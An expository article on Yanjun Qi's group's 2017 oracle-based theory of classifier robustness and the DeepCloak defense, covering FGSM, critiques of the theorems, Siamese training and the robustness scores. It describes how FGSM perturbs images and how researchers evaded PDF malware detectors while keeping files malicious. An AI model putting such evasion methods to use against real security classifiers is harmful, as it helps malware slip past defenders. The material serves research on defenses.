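# Yanjun Qi's 2017 theoretical framework for classifier robustness and the DeepCloak defense

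## Adversarial examples and the role of the oracle

In 2016 and 2017, Yanjun Qi's research group at the University of Virginia published two connected papers on why machine-learning classifiers fail when someone makes small, deliberate changes to their inputs. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as files into harmless and malicious. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Samples*, traced the failures to the features a classifier uses, which are the properties of an input that determine its answer. They claimed that a classifier is open to attack if it uses even one feature that a human labeller would not, however accurate it is on ordinary inputs. The other paper introduced DeepCloak, a defense that finds which features in a trained neural network are most disturbed by attacks and switches them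 off without retraining the network.

Wang and colleagues posted the first version of their paper to the preprint server arXiv on 1 December 2016, under a title that ended in "Under Adversarial Noise". The paper appeared in the workshop track of ICLR 2017, a large machine-learning conference, and had reached its twelfth version by September 2017. *DeepMask* (Gao, Wang and Qi, 2017) described the defense under its earlier name in February 2017. The poster *DeepCloak* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) announced the new name and added Zeming Lin and Weilin Xu as authors.

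### How a small change fools a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier changes its answer even though the right answer has not changed. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda. A network labels the original correctly but gives a different answer for an altered copy that people cannot tell from the original. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks in 2013 and found that an image altered to fool one network often fools others with a different design or different training data. In these attacks, the classifier has already been trained, and the attacker cannot change its training data.

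Researchers measure the size of a change, or perturbation, with a norm, which turns a list of changes into one number. Suppose an attacker shifts an input's three values by −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any value, here 0.1. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, here about 0.17. The L0 norm (not strictly a norm) counts how many values changed, here three. L2 and L∞ are the common choices, according to *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026). An L∞ limit lets the attacker alter every pixel of an image, as long as no pixel's value changes by more than the limit.

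Both Virginia papers rely on an attack from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It starts from the loss, the number that training tries to make small and that is large when the classifier's answer is wrong. For each input value, the attacker computes whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The attacker then moves every value by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

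x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ is the set of model parameters, and y is the correct label. The attack takes very little compute because it needs only one gradient.

The arithmetic is simplest in a classifier that adds up weighted inputs. Suppose the weights are (2, −1, 0.5), the input is (0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and the classifier answers "yes" whenever the score is positive. The score is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the answer is "yes". An attacker who can change each value by at most ε = 0.1 lowers the values with positive weights and raises the value with the negative weight, which gives (0.1, 0.4, 0.3). Each change lowers the score by 0.1 times the size of its weight, for a total drop of 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. The score falls to −0.05 and the answer flips to "no". Of the eight ways to shift all three values by 0.1, only this one flips the answer, so random noise of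 the same size would usually fail.

The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if a linear classifier has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the score can move by ε × m × n even though no single input moves by more than ε. An image has thousands of input values, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. FGSM is exact for a linear model, meaning that no other perturbation within the L∞ limit does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. FGSM is only an approximation for a neural network, but with the same ε it fooled one of their digit-recognition networks 89.4% of the time.

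They concluded from results like these that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Later evidence has weakened that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network is effectively linear around an input, and found more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions. FGSM still works as an attack, but its success does not establish why networks are vulnerable. Wang and colleagues' explanation, which is based on features, does not depend on the linear one being correct.

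### What the usual definition leaves out

Write f1 for the learned classifier, the trained model whose robustness is in question. The usual definition calls x′ an adversarial example for x when two things hold:

f1(x) ≠ f1(x′) and Δ(x, x′) < ε

An adversarial example under this definition changes the classifier's label while the perturbation, measured by some norm Δ, stays below a bound. This is still the usual definition, and *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes a definition of this kind as the most intuitive and widely accepted.

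Wang and colleagues objected that the formula omits what they call the oracle, f2, the process that gives the true labels for a task and so judges whether a change is small. The oracle could be a human annotator, for example. Without it, the definition implicitly assumes that an input close to x in the chosen norm has the same true label as x. This assumption fails if ε is too large. An attacker who may change pixels by a large enough amount can turn a 3 into an 8, and a classifier that then labels the image "8" is correct, even though the image meets the formula's definition of a successful attack.

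Earlier work also relied on an oracle, but tended to mention it in the commentary and not in the mathematics. Goodfellow and colleagues gave one justification for a small ε that doesn't involve a person, which is that an 8-bit image file discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to one. But for handwritten digits they used ε = 0.25, far above that threshold, and defended the choice by appealing to an oracle, noting that people can still read the digits without difficulty.

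People can also disagree with researchers about which perturbations are small. In an experiment described in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people trying to spot attacked images identified most of them once the perturbation reached 4/255, and over 80% at 8/255. Wang and colleagues' image tests use perturbations of up to 10/255. However, people can notice that an image looks grainy without changing their minds about what it shows, and a pixel norm doesn't directly measure either judgment.

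### Splitting the classifier and the oracle

To include the oracle in the definition, Wang and colleagues needed a way to express how different two inputs are *for the oracle*. They split both the learned classifier, f1, and the oracle, f2, into two steps. A feature extractor g turns the raw input into features, and a decision function c turns those features into a label. This gives f1 = c1 ∘ g1 and f2 = c2 ∘ g2, where ∘ means "apply the function on the right first". Each feature extractor produces its own feature space, with its own distance.

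| | Learned classifier | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process | f1 | f2 |
| Feature extractor | g1 | g2 |
| Decision function | c1 | c2 |
| Feature space | X1 | X2 |
| Distance between features | d1 | d2 |

For a deep neural network, g1 is every layer before the classification layer, and c1 is the classification layer. In a support vector machine, the kernel (a function that scores how similar two inputs are) determines both X1 and d1. Wang and colleagues also count feature selection as part of g1, including the implicit selection that occurs when a training penalty drives some weights to zero. They concede that an arbitrary function may be hard to split into g1 and c1. A neural network can be split at more than one layer, and an earlier split would give a different feature space, so the choice of layer is partly a convention.

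Because of this split, two inputs can be close under one measure and far apart under another. If a person ignores the background when naming the animal in a photograph, g2 discards the background, so repainting it leaves d2 at or near zero however many pixels change. But if a network's g1 picks up the background, d1 between the original and repainted photographs may be large.

### Definition 2.2

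With these pieces in place, Wang and colleagues' Definition 2.2 calls x′ an adversarial example for x when three conditions hold together:

- The learned classifier gives the two inputs different labels: f1(x) ≠ f1(x′).
- The oracle gives them the same label: f2(x) = f2(x′).
- The two inputs are close in the oracle's feature space: d2(g2(x), g2(x′)) < δ2, where δ2 is a small constant.

The definition needs both conditions on the oracle. If it required only the same true label, any two photographs of pandas would qualify whenever the classifier got one of them wrong, and the term would cover every ordinary error. If it required only closeness, it would include pairs on either side of a real boundary, such as two scrawled digits that a reader would call a 3 and an 8. Wang and colleagues note that the same-label condition becomes redundant if the oracle almost never switches labels between close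 inputs, which is the assumption they found hidden in the usual definition. The same two conditions also define strong-robustness, the property their theorems are about. A classifier is strong-robust if it almost always gives the same label to both inputs in a pair that meets these conditions.

*Get Global Guarantees* points out that under the usual definition it is unclear which of the two inputs is the adversarial one, since each is a small perturbation of the other. The revised version, Definition 2.2, has the same problem. It does not require the classifier to be right about x, so a change that corrects a mistake also satisfies all three conditions. At least one of the two answers must be wrong, but the definition does not identify which.

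### Who or what can be an oracle

The framework assumes that an oracle extracts features and then applies a decision function to them. Wang and colleagues offered two cases to support this assumption.

For human vision, they drew on the neuroscientists James DiCarlo and David Cox, who in 2007 described object recognition as a gradual re-representation of the image. Signals from the eye pass along the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas called V1, V2, V4 and IT. Each area transforms the image into a new form, until a simple rule can tell objects apart. The rule could be as basic as a weighted sum with a threshold, which neurons could plausibly compute in a single step. In the framework, the stream is g2 and the rule is c2. This split is a reasonable picture of a human labeller, but it gives no formula for X2 or d2, so it cannot be used to compute whether two photographs lie within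 δ2 of each other.

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) attacked PDFrate and Hidost, two programs that detect malicious PDF files. They took 500 malicious files that both programs caught and randomly deleted, inserted or replaced parts of each document. They kept the most promising variants and altered those again. They checked whether the classifier now called each variant harmless and whether the variant was still malicious. To test for malicious behavior, they used the Cuckoo sandbox, which opens the file in a virtual machine with a real PDF reader and records what it does. If the variant still contacted the same internet addresses as the original, they counted the malicious behavior as intact. The search succeeded against both classifiers for all 500 files.

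One of their examples shows why distance in the oracle's terms matters. They inserted ordinary pages into a malicious PDF, which increased it from 1 page to 68 and made the file about fourteen times as large. PDFrate's score for it fell from 0.998 to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5 for calling a file malicious. This is an enormous change by almost any norm on the file's contents, so the usual definition would rule it out as an adversarial example. The file's behavior in the sandbox had not changed in any relevant way. PDFrate had learned, among other things, that malicious PDFs rarely contain fonts, which was true of its training files because their makers had not added any text.

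Wang and colleagues explain that a classifier is useful even though the sandbox can tell whether a PDF is malicious, because the sandbox is slow and takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues, for example, ran 16 virtual machines in parallel to test 1,000 files an hour, which is about a minute of machine time per file.

Even a faster sandbox could not have replaced the classifiers, because Xu and colleagues used it only to check whether one *known* malicious behavior had survived, not to judge unfamiliar files. When they opened 9,688 malicious PDFs in it, only 1,414 showed any network activity, partly because the simulated network was imperfect and partly, they suspected, because some malware detects that it is in a sandbox. The results also varied between runs. Over ten runs of each of the 500 files, the recorded behavior matched its most common form 95% of the time on average, but only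 50% of the time for the least consistent file. The sandbox is therefore a good test of whether x and x′ share a label when x is known malware, which is what the same-label condition requires. But it falls short of the framework's f2, which assigns a true label to every possible input.

The gap is wider for images because no sandbox exists for human perception. Wang and colleagues therefore used the L∞ norm on pixels as a proxy for d2 in their experiments, although they had criticized this kind of measure. Gao and colleagues did much the same in the DeepCloak work. Their formal definition requires only that the classifier's label change and that the perturbation stay below ε, and they mention the human eye in the sentence after it.

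## What the theorems say and whether the proofs hold

Nobody can compute the oracle's distance for images, but a theory can take that distance as given and ask what a safe classifier would have to be like. Wang and colleagues did this in four theorems and two corollaries about strong-robustness. Their Definition 4.1 states the property as a probability:

P( f1(x) = f1(x′) | f2(x) = f2(x′), d2(g2(x), g2(x′)) < δ2 ) > 1 − η

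The vertical bar means "given that", and η is a small constant. With η = 0.01, a strong-robust classifier gives different labels to fewer than one in a hundred of the pairs that are close by the oracle's measure and that the oracle labels the same.

The definition of strong-robustness does not require accuracy. Wang and colleagues point out that a classifier that outputs 1 for every input is strong-robust but useless.

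Their main results also assume that the classifier is continuous almost everywhere. Under Definition 8.1, this means that almost every input has some radius, measured in feature space, within which all other inputs share its label. "Almost every" permits exceptions whose total probability is zero, such as the points exactly on a decision boundary. Wang and colleagues argue that nearly all popular classifiers meet this condition, and that a classifier that didn't would fail even under random noise.

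### The theorems and their corollaries

To compare the classifier with the oracle, Wang and colleagues express both distances as functions of the raw inputs. They define d1′(x, x′) as d1(g1(x), g1(x′)), and d2′ in the same way for the oracle. Both are pseudometrics, which behave like ordinary distances except that two different inputs can be at distance zero. For example, if g1 keeps only the first three values of an input, d1′ is zero between any two inputs that differ only in the fourth.

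The condition at the center of the theory, numbered 4.6, links the two:

for all x, x′: d2′(x, x′) < δ2 ⇒ d1′(x, x′) < δ1

In words, inputs that are close for the oracle are also close for the classifier. Wang and colleagues describe this as the classifier having a "finer topology" than the oracle. A topology is a collection of open sets, which they build from balls. A ball is the set of all inputs within some distance of a given point. One topology is finer than another if it contains all of the other's open sets.

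Theorem 4.4, the main result, states that a classifier that is continuous almost everywhere is strong-robust if and only if its topology is finer than the oracle's. Theorem 4.2 has a stronger premise and proves only one direction. If the classifier's and oracle's feature spaces are topologically equivalent, so that closeness in either implies closeness in the other, then the classifier is strong-robust. Theorems 4.3 and 4.5 cover classifiers that may not be continuous, with the added assumption that the classifier gives different labels to less than a fraction η of the pairs that are close in both spaces and have the same oracle label.

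Corollary 5.1 contains the paper's best-known claim. A classifier that uses all of the oracle's features plus at least one more is not strong-robust, however accurate it is, if both distances are norms.

For example, suppose an input has two features, x1 and x2. The oracle labels it by the sign of x1, while the classifier uses the sign of x1 + 3·x2. If x2 always has the same sign as x1 in the data, the classifier makes no mistakes there. At the input (1, 1) the classifier's score is 4, so both labels are positive. An attacker then changes x2, moving the input to (1, −0.5). The score becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the classifier's label flips. The oracle uses only x1, which is still 1, so the input has not moved in the oracle's feature space.

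In Wang and colleagues' spam example, a sender can add words in a font too small for a person to see, and a filter that counts those words uses a feature that the reader does not. Wang and colleagues also use the corollary to explain why one attack often fools several networks, suggesting that different networks learn similar unnecessary features.

Corollary 5.2, which they nickname "norm doesn't matter", covers the opposite situation. If the classifier and the oracle share a feature space and both distances are norms, the classifier is strong-robust, even if the norms differ. Together with the theorems, the corollaries give four cases:

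| Features the classifier uses | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Some unnecessary ones, but not all of the oracle's | No | No |
| All of the oracle's, plus unnecessary ones | No | Yes |
| Exactly the oracle's | Yes | Yes |
| Some of the oracle's and no others | Yes | No |

Wang and colleagues conclude that, as long as the classifier is continuous, its strong-robustness depends only on the feature extractor g1, not on the decision function c1.

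One entry on accuracy is too strong, because a classifier can miss the oracle's feature and still be accurate if another feature matches it perfectly in the data. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) had already constructed such a case in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Each image contains one vertical or horizontal line, and they raised every pixel of the vertical-line images by a small amount a and lowered every pixel of the horizontal-line images by a. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right, although it ignores the direction of the line, which is what a person would look at. The example otherwise fits the idea behind Corollary 5.1, since subtracting slightly more than a from every pixel of a vertical-line image flips the classifier's answer. Fawzi and colleagues instead concluded from it that linear classifiers are not flexible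 enough to capture the line's direction.

### Finer or coarser?

The following checks apply the paper's own definitions to small examples. They do not come from a published rebuttal.

The first problem is the definition of "finer". In the two-feature case, the inputs within δ2 of a given point for the oracle form an endless vertical strip, because x2 can take any value. This strip is also an open set for the classifier, which has many other open sets, such as disks. By Wang and colleagues' Definition 10.3, the classifier therefore has the finer topology, and Theorem 4.4 implies that it is strong-robust. But an attacker can easily fool it by moving an input from (1, 1) to (1, −0.5).

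Condition 4.6 describes a *coarser* topology for the classifier, not a finer one, if it holds for every δ1, however small, with a suitable δ2. The proof of Theorem 4.4 goes wrong where it moves from the standard meaning of "finer" to the one in condition 4.6. Wang and colleagues infer that because the oracle's ball is an open set for the classifier, one of the classifier's own balls contains it. But the oracle's ball can be an endless strip and the classifier's balls disks, and no disk contains an endless strip. The proof of Corollary 5.1 reverses the term, describing the oracle's topology as finer although the oracle has fewer features. The results are intelligible only if "finer" means condition 4.6, so the remaining checks use that meaning.

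The term "topologically equivalent" needs a similar correction. Under Definition 10.1, two feature spaces are equivalent if some continuous and reversible map connects them. Suppose the oracle uses only x1 and the classifier uses only x2. Each feature space is then the real line, so they are equivalent, and Theorem 4.2 and Corollary 5.2 as worded imply that the classifier is strong-robust. But a change in x2 can flip the classifier's output without affecting the oracle's. The results require both to use the same features, not just the same number of them. Wang and colleagues' commentary on the corollary suggests they meant this.

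### Distant inputs can share a label

If we interpret Theorem 4.4 using condition 4.6, its "only if" half means that every classifier that violates the condition can be fooled. To prove this, Wang and colleagues take two inputs that are close for the oracle but far apart for the classifier, and conclude from continuity that the classifier gives them different labels. But continuity only guarantees that nearby inputs share a label, not that distant ones get different labels. Two photographs of cats can be far apart in a network's feature space and both get the label "cat".

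A classifier that extracts both x1 and x2 but always answers 1 is a counterexample. It violates condition 4.6 because inputs that are identical for the oracle can be arbitrarily far apart in x2. Yet it is strong-robust, as Wang and colleagues say of constant classifiers.

A more useful counterexample is a classifier that outputs the sign of x1 + 0·x2. It extracts the unnecessary feature, x2, but gives it no weight. Its outputs match the oracle's on every input, so it has no adversarial examples, but by Corollary 5.1 it is not strong-robust.

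Wang and colleagues count some kinds of feature selection as part of g1, so a feature with zero weight might not count as used. But for neural networks they assign the last layer's weights to c1, so excluding a feature because its weight there is zero means accepting that c1 matters. Excluding zero-weight features also doesn't address small weights. Suppose the classifier answers by the sign of x1 + 0.001·x2, and both features lie between −1 and 1. Changing x2 can then flip the answer only if x1 is within 0.001 of zero, which is true of one input in a thousand if x1 is spread evenly over its range. An attacker can do almost nothing with x2, even though it is an unnecessary feature that the classifier uses. The corollary lets features range over all real numbers, so a large enough change in x2 could flip the answer however small its nonzero weight, but real inputs such as pixels have limits.

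An attacker can alter an unnecessary feature, but the decision function determines how much this achieves. The claim that one such feature always prevents strong-robustness is false as stated.

### Inputs near the boundary

The "if" half of the theorem has a different gap. Definition 8.1 gives each input its own safe radius, which can be tiny for an input near the decision boundary. In the proofs, Wang and colleagues use a stronger statement, Equation 8.1, in which one radius applies to all inputs and the probability of a split pair is zero.

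The stronger statement does not follow. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the classifier switches its label at 0.5. Every input except 0.5 has a safe radius equal to its distance from 0.5, so the classifier is continuous almost everywhere. Suppose we then pick a random input and a random neighbor within 0.1 of it. Only the 20% of inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 can have a neighbor across the boundary. On average, a quarter of their neighbors are across it, so 5% of pairs straddle the boundary. This share shrinks in proportion to the radius but stays above zero for any positive radius.

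The same example also refutes the claim that the probability in Definition 4.1 is always exactly 0 or 1 for a continuous classifier. If the oracle uses the same single feature but switches its label at 0.8, it labels all the pairs near 0.5 alike, and the probability is about 95%.

Wang and colleagues' example for the value 0, a classifier with one extra feature, is also wrong. In the two-feature case, suppose x1 and x2 are both spread evenly between −1 and 1. Two inputs with almost the same x1 but unrelated values of x2 then get the same label about 52% of the time.

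They defend continuity for neural networks by arguing that changing the input changes the output by at most a constant times the size of the change. This is true of the scores a network computes, but the label still switches wherever the two highest scores cross, even if the scores vary smoothly.

Theorems 4.3 and 4.5 avoid the problem because they do not rely on Equation 8.1, but they prove little. Condition 4.6 already ensures that pairs close for the oracle are close for the classifier, so the extra assumption, that the classifier rarely assigns different labels to pairs that are close for both, just restates strong-robustness.

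Wang and colleagues discuss boundary pairs, but as a rare complication that arises when, for example, the set of possible inputs is finite. In their example with ten inputs, the classifier has the oracle's features but a badly placed boundary, and it splits 60% of the relevant pairs. They acknowledge that c1 matters in such cases. But the set of digital images is also finite. Their list of notation describes an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, as 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. They note that people usually rescale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1, but rescaling does not enlarge the set.

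### How much the norm matters

Corollary 5.2 relies on the standard theorem that all norms on an n-dimensional space produce the same topology, so a ball in one norm always contains some smaller ball in another. But the theorem doesn't limit how much smaller the second ball may be, and an attacker's chances depend on its size.

The L2 norm of a perturbation is between its L∞ norm and √n times that norm, where n is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √n is about 55. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) uses this factor to convert robustness certificates, which guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label, from the L2 norm to the L∞ norm. An L2 certificate has to reach 0.4347 to cover every perturbation with an L∞ norm of up to 2/255, or 0.0078. Researchers have made this conversion for randomized smoothing,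 a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The resulting guarantees covered 62.6% of images at 2/255 and 10% at 16/255, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all values, converts just as badly. In *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021), an L1 certificate of 4 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.072, about half the paper's target of 0.141.

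The choice of norm also affects training. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that, in a simple statistical setting, a model must give up some robustness to one type of perturbation to gain robustness to another. Models trained on handwritten digits against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together reached only 50% accuracy under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) still found a gap when it tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Their average robustness across several norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than their robustness to L∞ attacks alone, and their worst-case robustness across norms was 23.5 points lower.

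These results don't directly contradict the corollary, because they concern norms on pixels rather than on features. But they undercut the practical advice Wang and colleagues drew from it, that switching to a different norm when training a classifier may not improve its robustness. We can't tell whether switching would help from the fact that two norms share a topology, because a topology contains no information about sizes.

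### Random pairs and deliberate attacks

Definition 4.1 has a weakness that fixing the proofs would not remove. It measures how often the classifier gives different labels to a *random* pair of close inputs, but an attacker chooses the pair. Wang and colleagues write "for all x, x′" before the formula, which suggests that they meant the worst case, but the phrase has no effect because the probability already averages over x and x′. They also don't specify how to draw the pairs, and the probability can depend heavily on that.

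Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 input values and weights that are all 1 or −1, and the oracle ignores any change of up to ε in each value. If noise moves every value by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 55ε. Random noise flips an input whose score is 277ε from zero, five times that shift, less than once in a million tries. FGSM moves every value in the harmful direction and shifts the score by 3,072ε, about eleven times what it needs to flip that input. If all inputs have scores of about this size and the pairs come from random noise, the classifier passes Definition 4.1 with η at one in a million, even though an attacker can flip every input.

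Fawzi and colleagues proved that linear classifiers in general are more robust to random noise than to adversarial perturbations, by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of input values. The two-feature case shows the same mismatch at a smaller scale. A random pair of inputs gets the same label about half the time, while an attacker who can set x2 anywhere between −1 and 1 can change the label of every input.

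### A version that holds

Part of the theory survives all of these objections. Suppose condition 4.6 holds, so that any two inputs within δ2 of each other for the oracle are within δ1 for the classifier. Suppose also that an input's features lie farther than δ1 from the classifier's decision boundary. Then no change smaller than δ2 can flip the label, because such a change moves the features by less than δ1, and no point that close has a different label.

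This version needs no topology, continuity or probability, and it covers the worst case instead of an average. It also uses both parts of the classifier, since g1 determines how far the features can move and c1 determines how far away the boundary is. Its guarantee applies to one input at a time. Researchers were pursuing such guarantees in the same period, and a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS wrote that *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) gave the first formal one they knew of.

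For the classifier that uses x1 + 3·x2, suppose that the oracle also used x2 and would register any change of 0.1 or more in either feature. Two inputs that are close for this oracle are less than 0.15 apart in a straight line. The input (1, 1) is about 1.26 from the classifier's boundary, much farther than that, so it is safe. The original oracle ignores x2, so x2 can change by any amount without the oracle registering it. No value of δ1 then satisfies condition 4.6, so no input has a guarantee.

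## DeepCloak and the experiments behind the theory

Wang and colleagues supported their theory with measurements that compare random noise with deliberate attacks. They tested five trained image classifiers on test images perturbed with either random noise or FGSM. Both methods change every pixel value by the same amount, which the researchers call the attack power and measure on a scale from 0 to 255. Random noise raises or lowers each value with equal probability, while FGSM uses the sign of the gradient. The two perturbations therefore have the same L∞ norm and differ only in their signs.

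| Network | Clean images | Random noise, power 10 | FGSM, power 1 | FGSM, power 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-layer residual network, ImageNet | 94.11% | 92.88% | 58.33% | 38.53% |
| OverFeat | 79.44% | 77.62% | 59.22% | 34.85% |
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 94.31% | 94.30% | 92.94% | 29.61% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 95.30% | 95.30% | 85.27% | 25.29% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 93.95% | 93.77% | 78.07% | 20.92% |

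(ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. A residual network has shortcuts that let signals skip layers, and VGG is an older design without them.)

With random noise at power 10, the CIFAR-10 residual network misclassifies about one more image in ten thousand, while FGSM at the same power reduces its number of correct answers by about two thirds. If the pairs in Definition 4.1 came from random noise, this network would probably count as strong-robust.

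Wang and colleagues explain the gap geometrically. The images that a network's features treat as close to a given image form a very thin ellipsoid in pixel space, and an attacker moves along the thin direction. They suggest that the corresponding shape for a human has no very thin directions. This is plausible, but the experiment recorded labels, not distances between features, so it can't separate the effect of the feature extractor from that of the decision function. The linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues also predicts a large gap. The measurements show that the networks are vulnerable but don't support one explanation over the other.

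### Siamese training

Condition 4.6 requires that any two inputs that are close for the oracle also be close for the classifier. Wang and colleagues tried to train networks toward this condition with a method they call Siamese training. They feed an image and a randomly perturbed version of it through two copies of a network that share weights. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the straight-line distance between the two images' features just before the classification layer. The method assumes that a small random change to the pixels is also small for the oracle.

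If this were the only objective, a network could satisfy it by giving every image the same features, which would make them useless. The trained network did not do this, since its accuracy on clean images stayed at about 94%.

The main comparison was with stability training, an existing method that also uses randomly perturbed copies but penalizes differences between the network's outputs instead of its features. Wang and colleagues argued for working on the features because close features guarantee close outputs, while close outputs don't guarantee close features. They tested both methods on a VGG network and CIFAR-10, using FGSM:

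| Training method | Power 0 | Power 1 | Power 5 | Power 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese training | 93.96% | 93.88% | 81.21% | 65.98% |
| Stability training | 93.81% | 78.01% | 36.33% | 20.25% |
| Neither (original network) | 93.95% | 78.07% | 37.67% | 20.92% |

A gain of 45 points at power 10 is large, but the table lacks the most important comparison, which is with adversarial training. This method adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data, and Wang and colleagues themselves considered it the most successful defense so far. They wrote that they left it out on CIFAR-10 because earlier versions did not work on networks with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. They noted, however, that a recent paper had published ways around the problem. Stability training was a weak substitute because its inventors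 had designed it for ordinary noise.

The missing comparison is available for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where Siamese training did worse than both stability training and adversarial training. At power 10, the original network scored 91.53%, Siamese training 92.76%, stability training 93.30% and adversarial training 95.57%. Siamese training, which penalizes features, therefore beat stability training, which penalizes outputs, by a wide margin on one dataset and lost slightly on the other. The MNIST test was also mild, since a power of 10 is about 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1, and Goodfellow and colleagues had attacked digits with 0.25.

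### The ARC and ARCA scores

Strong-robustness is all or nothing, so Wang and colleagues also proposed a score for how far a classifier falls short of it, called Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers (ARC). For each image, we find the closest input that the classifier labels differently, and measure how far away it is for the oracle. ARC is the average of these distances:

ARC(f1, f2) = E[ d2(x, x′) ]

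If no such input exists within δ2, the image counts as δ2. A second score, ARCA, also takes account of accuracy:

ARCA = accuracy × ARC / δ2

With the L∞ norm standing in for d2, ARC should be the average size of the smallest pixel change that flips the label. The published numbers come from a simpler calculation. For the original VGG network, the accuracies under FGSM at powers 0 to 10 add up as follows:

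0.9395 + 0.7807 + 0.6138 + 0.5007 + 0.4286 + 0.3767 + 0.3360 + 0.2970 + 0.2623 + 0.2353 + 0.2092 = 4.9798

This equals the ARC that Wang and colleagues report. The same sum gives their ARC for all seven combinations of dataset and training method. Multiplying the sum by clean accuracy and dividing by 11 gives their ARCA.

The sum is the average power at which FGSM first fools the network, provided that an image, once misclassified, stays misclassified at higher powers. For example, an image first misclassified at power 4 was classified correctly at powers 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it adds 4 to the total before averaging. An image classified correctly at every power adds 11.

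But the definition is based on the smallest of all possible changes, and FGSM produces only one change at each power. A better attack might fool the network on the same image at power 1, which would lower the score. The ARC of 8.9332 for Siamese training, up from 4.9798, therefore measures resistance to FGSM and could overstate how far images are from the nearest adversarial example.

The calculation also mixes in accuracy, because an image the network misclassifies from the start counts as zero. Wang and colleagues' Theorem 12.3 states that ARC divided by δ2 equals 1 exactly when a classifier is strong-robust. A classifier that always answers "cat" is strong-robust, so it should score 1. But on CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test images are cats, summing its accuracies gives 1.1 out of 11, or 0.1. ARCA would multiply this by the 10% accuracy again, giving 0.01.

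### How DeepCloak chooses its mask

Siamese training has to change a network's weights. DeepCloak keeps the trained weights and removes features instead, on the reasoning of Corollary 5.1 that unnecessary features are what an attacker exploits. Gao and colleagues had no direct way to identify those features, because that would require knowing the oracle's. They used sensitivity to attack as a substitute, and built the mask in four steps:

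1. Start a running total at zero for each feature in the layer just before the classification layer.
2. For each training image, make an attacked copy with FGSM. Run both images through the network, and add the absolute difference in each feature to that feature's total.
3. Rank the features by their totals. Give the top few percent a mask value of 0 and all the others a mask value of 1.
4. Insert a layer that multiplies each feature by its mask value.

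Suppose a layer has three features, with values (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) for a clean image and (2.1, 1.7, 0.8) for its attacked copy. The features differ by 0.1, 1.2 and 0.2. If the second feature also has the largest total difference over the whole training set, DeepCloak sets it to zero for every future input, attacked or not. Building the mask takes one gradient and two passes through the network for each image, which is far less computation than training.

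The ranking doesn't account for how much each feature matters to the answer. Suppose an attack moves one feature by 2, but the last layer gives that feature a weight of 0.01, so the score changes by only 0.02. A second feature moves by 0.5 and has a weight of 1, which changes the score by 0.5. DeepCloak would mask the first feature before the second, although the second has 25 times the effect on the score. Multiplying each change by the corresponding weights before adding it to the total would have addressed this with almost no extra computation.

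### Results on CIFAR-10

Gao and colleagues tested the method on a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Without a mask, the network correctly classified 29.61% of attacked test images, a measure called adversarial accuracy. Wang and colleagues had reported the same figure at attack power 10, the default setting in the code Gao and colleagues released.

| Features masked | Adversarial accuracy | Clean accuracy |
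|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.61% | 94.30% |
| 1% | 39.23% | 93.72% |
| 2% | 42.34% | 91.32% |
| 3% | 41.40% | 90.93% |
| 4% | 41.46% | 89.54% |
| 5% | 42.29% | 90.00% |
| 6% | 41.73% | 90.17% |

The main result in the poster by Gao and colleagues is that masking the most sensitive 1% of features raises accuracy under attack by 9.6 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points. Masking the next 1% adds only 3.1 points under attack and lowers clean accuracy by another 2.4. Masking more than 2% brings no further gain.

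The benefit comes from removing a small group of features at the top of the ranking, rather than from removing features in general. In the table above, removing another 4% of features after the first 2% leaves adversarial accuracy within about a point of where it was. Gao and colleagues also proposed taking the output label into account when choosing a mask, since an attack on a picture of a ship may use different features from an attack on a picture of a dog.

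Masking 2% of features gave the best result, a gain of 12.7 points. Siamese training added 45 points to a VGG network under the same kind of attack, but it required changing the network's weights.

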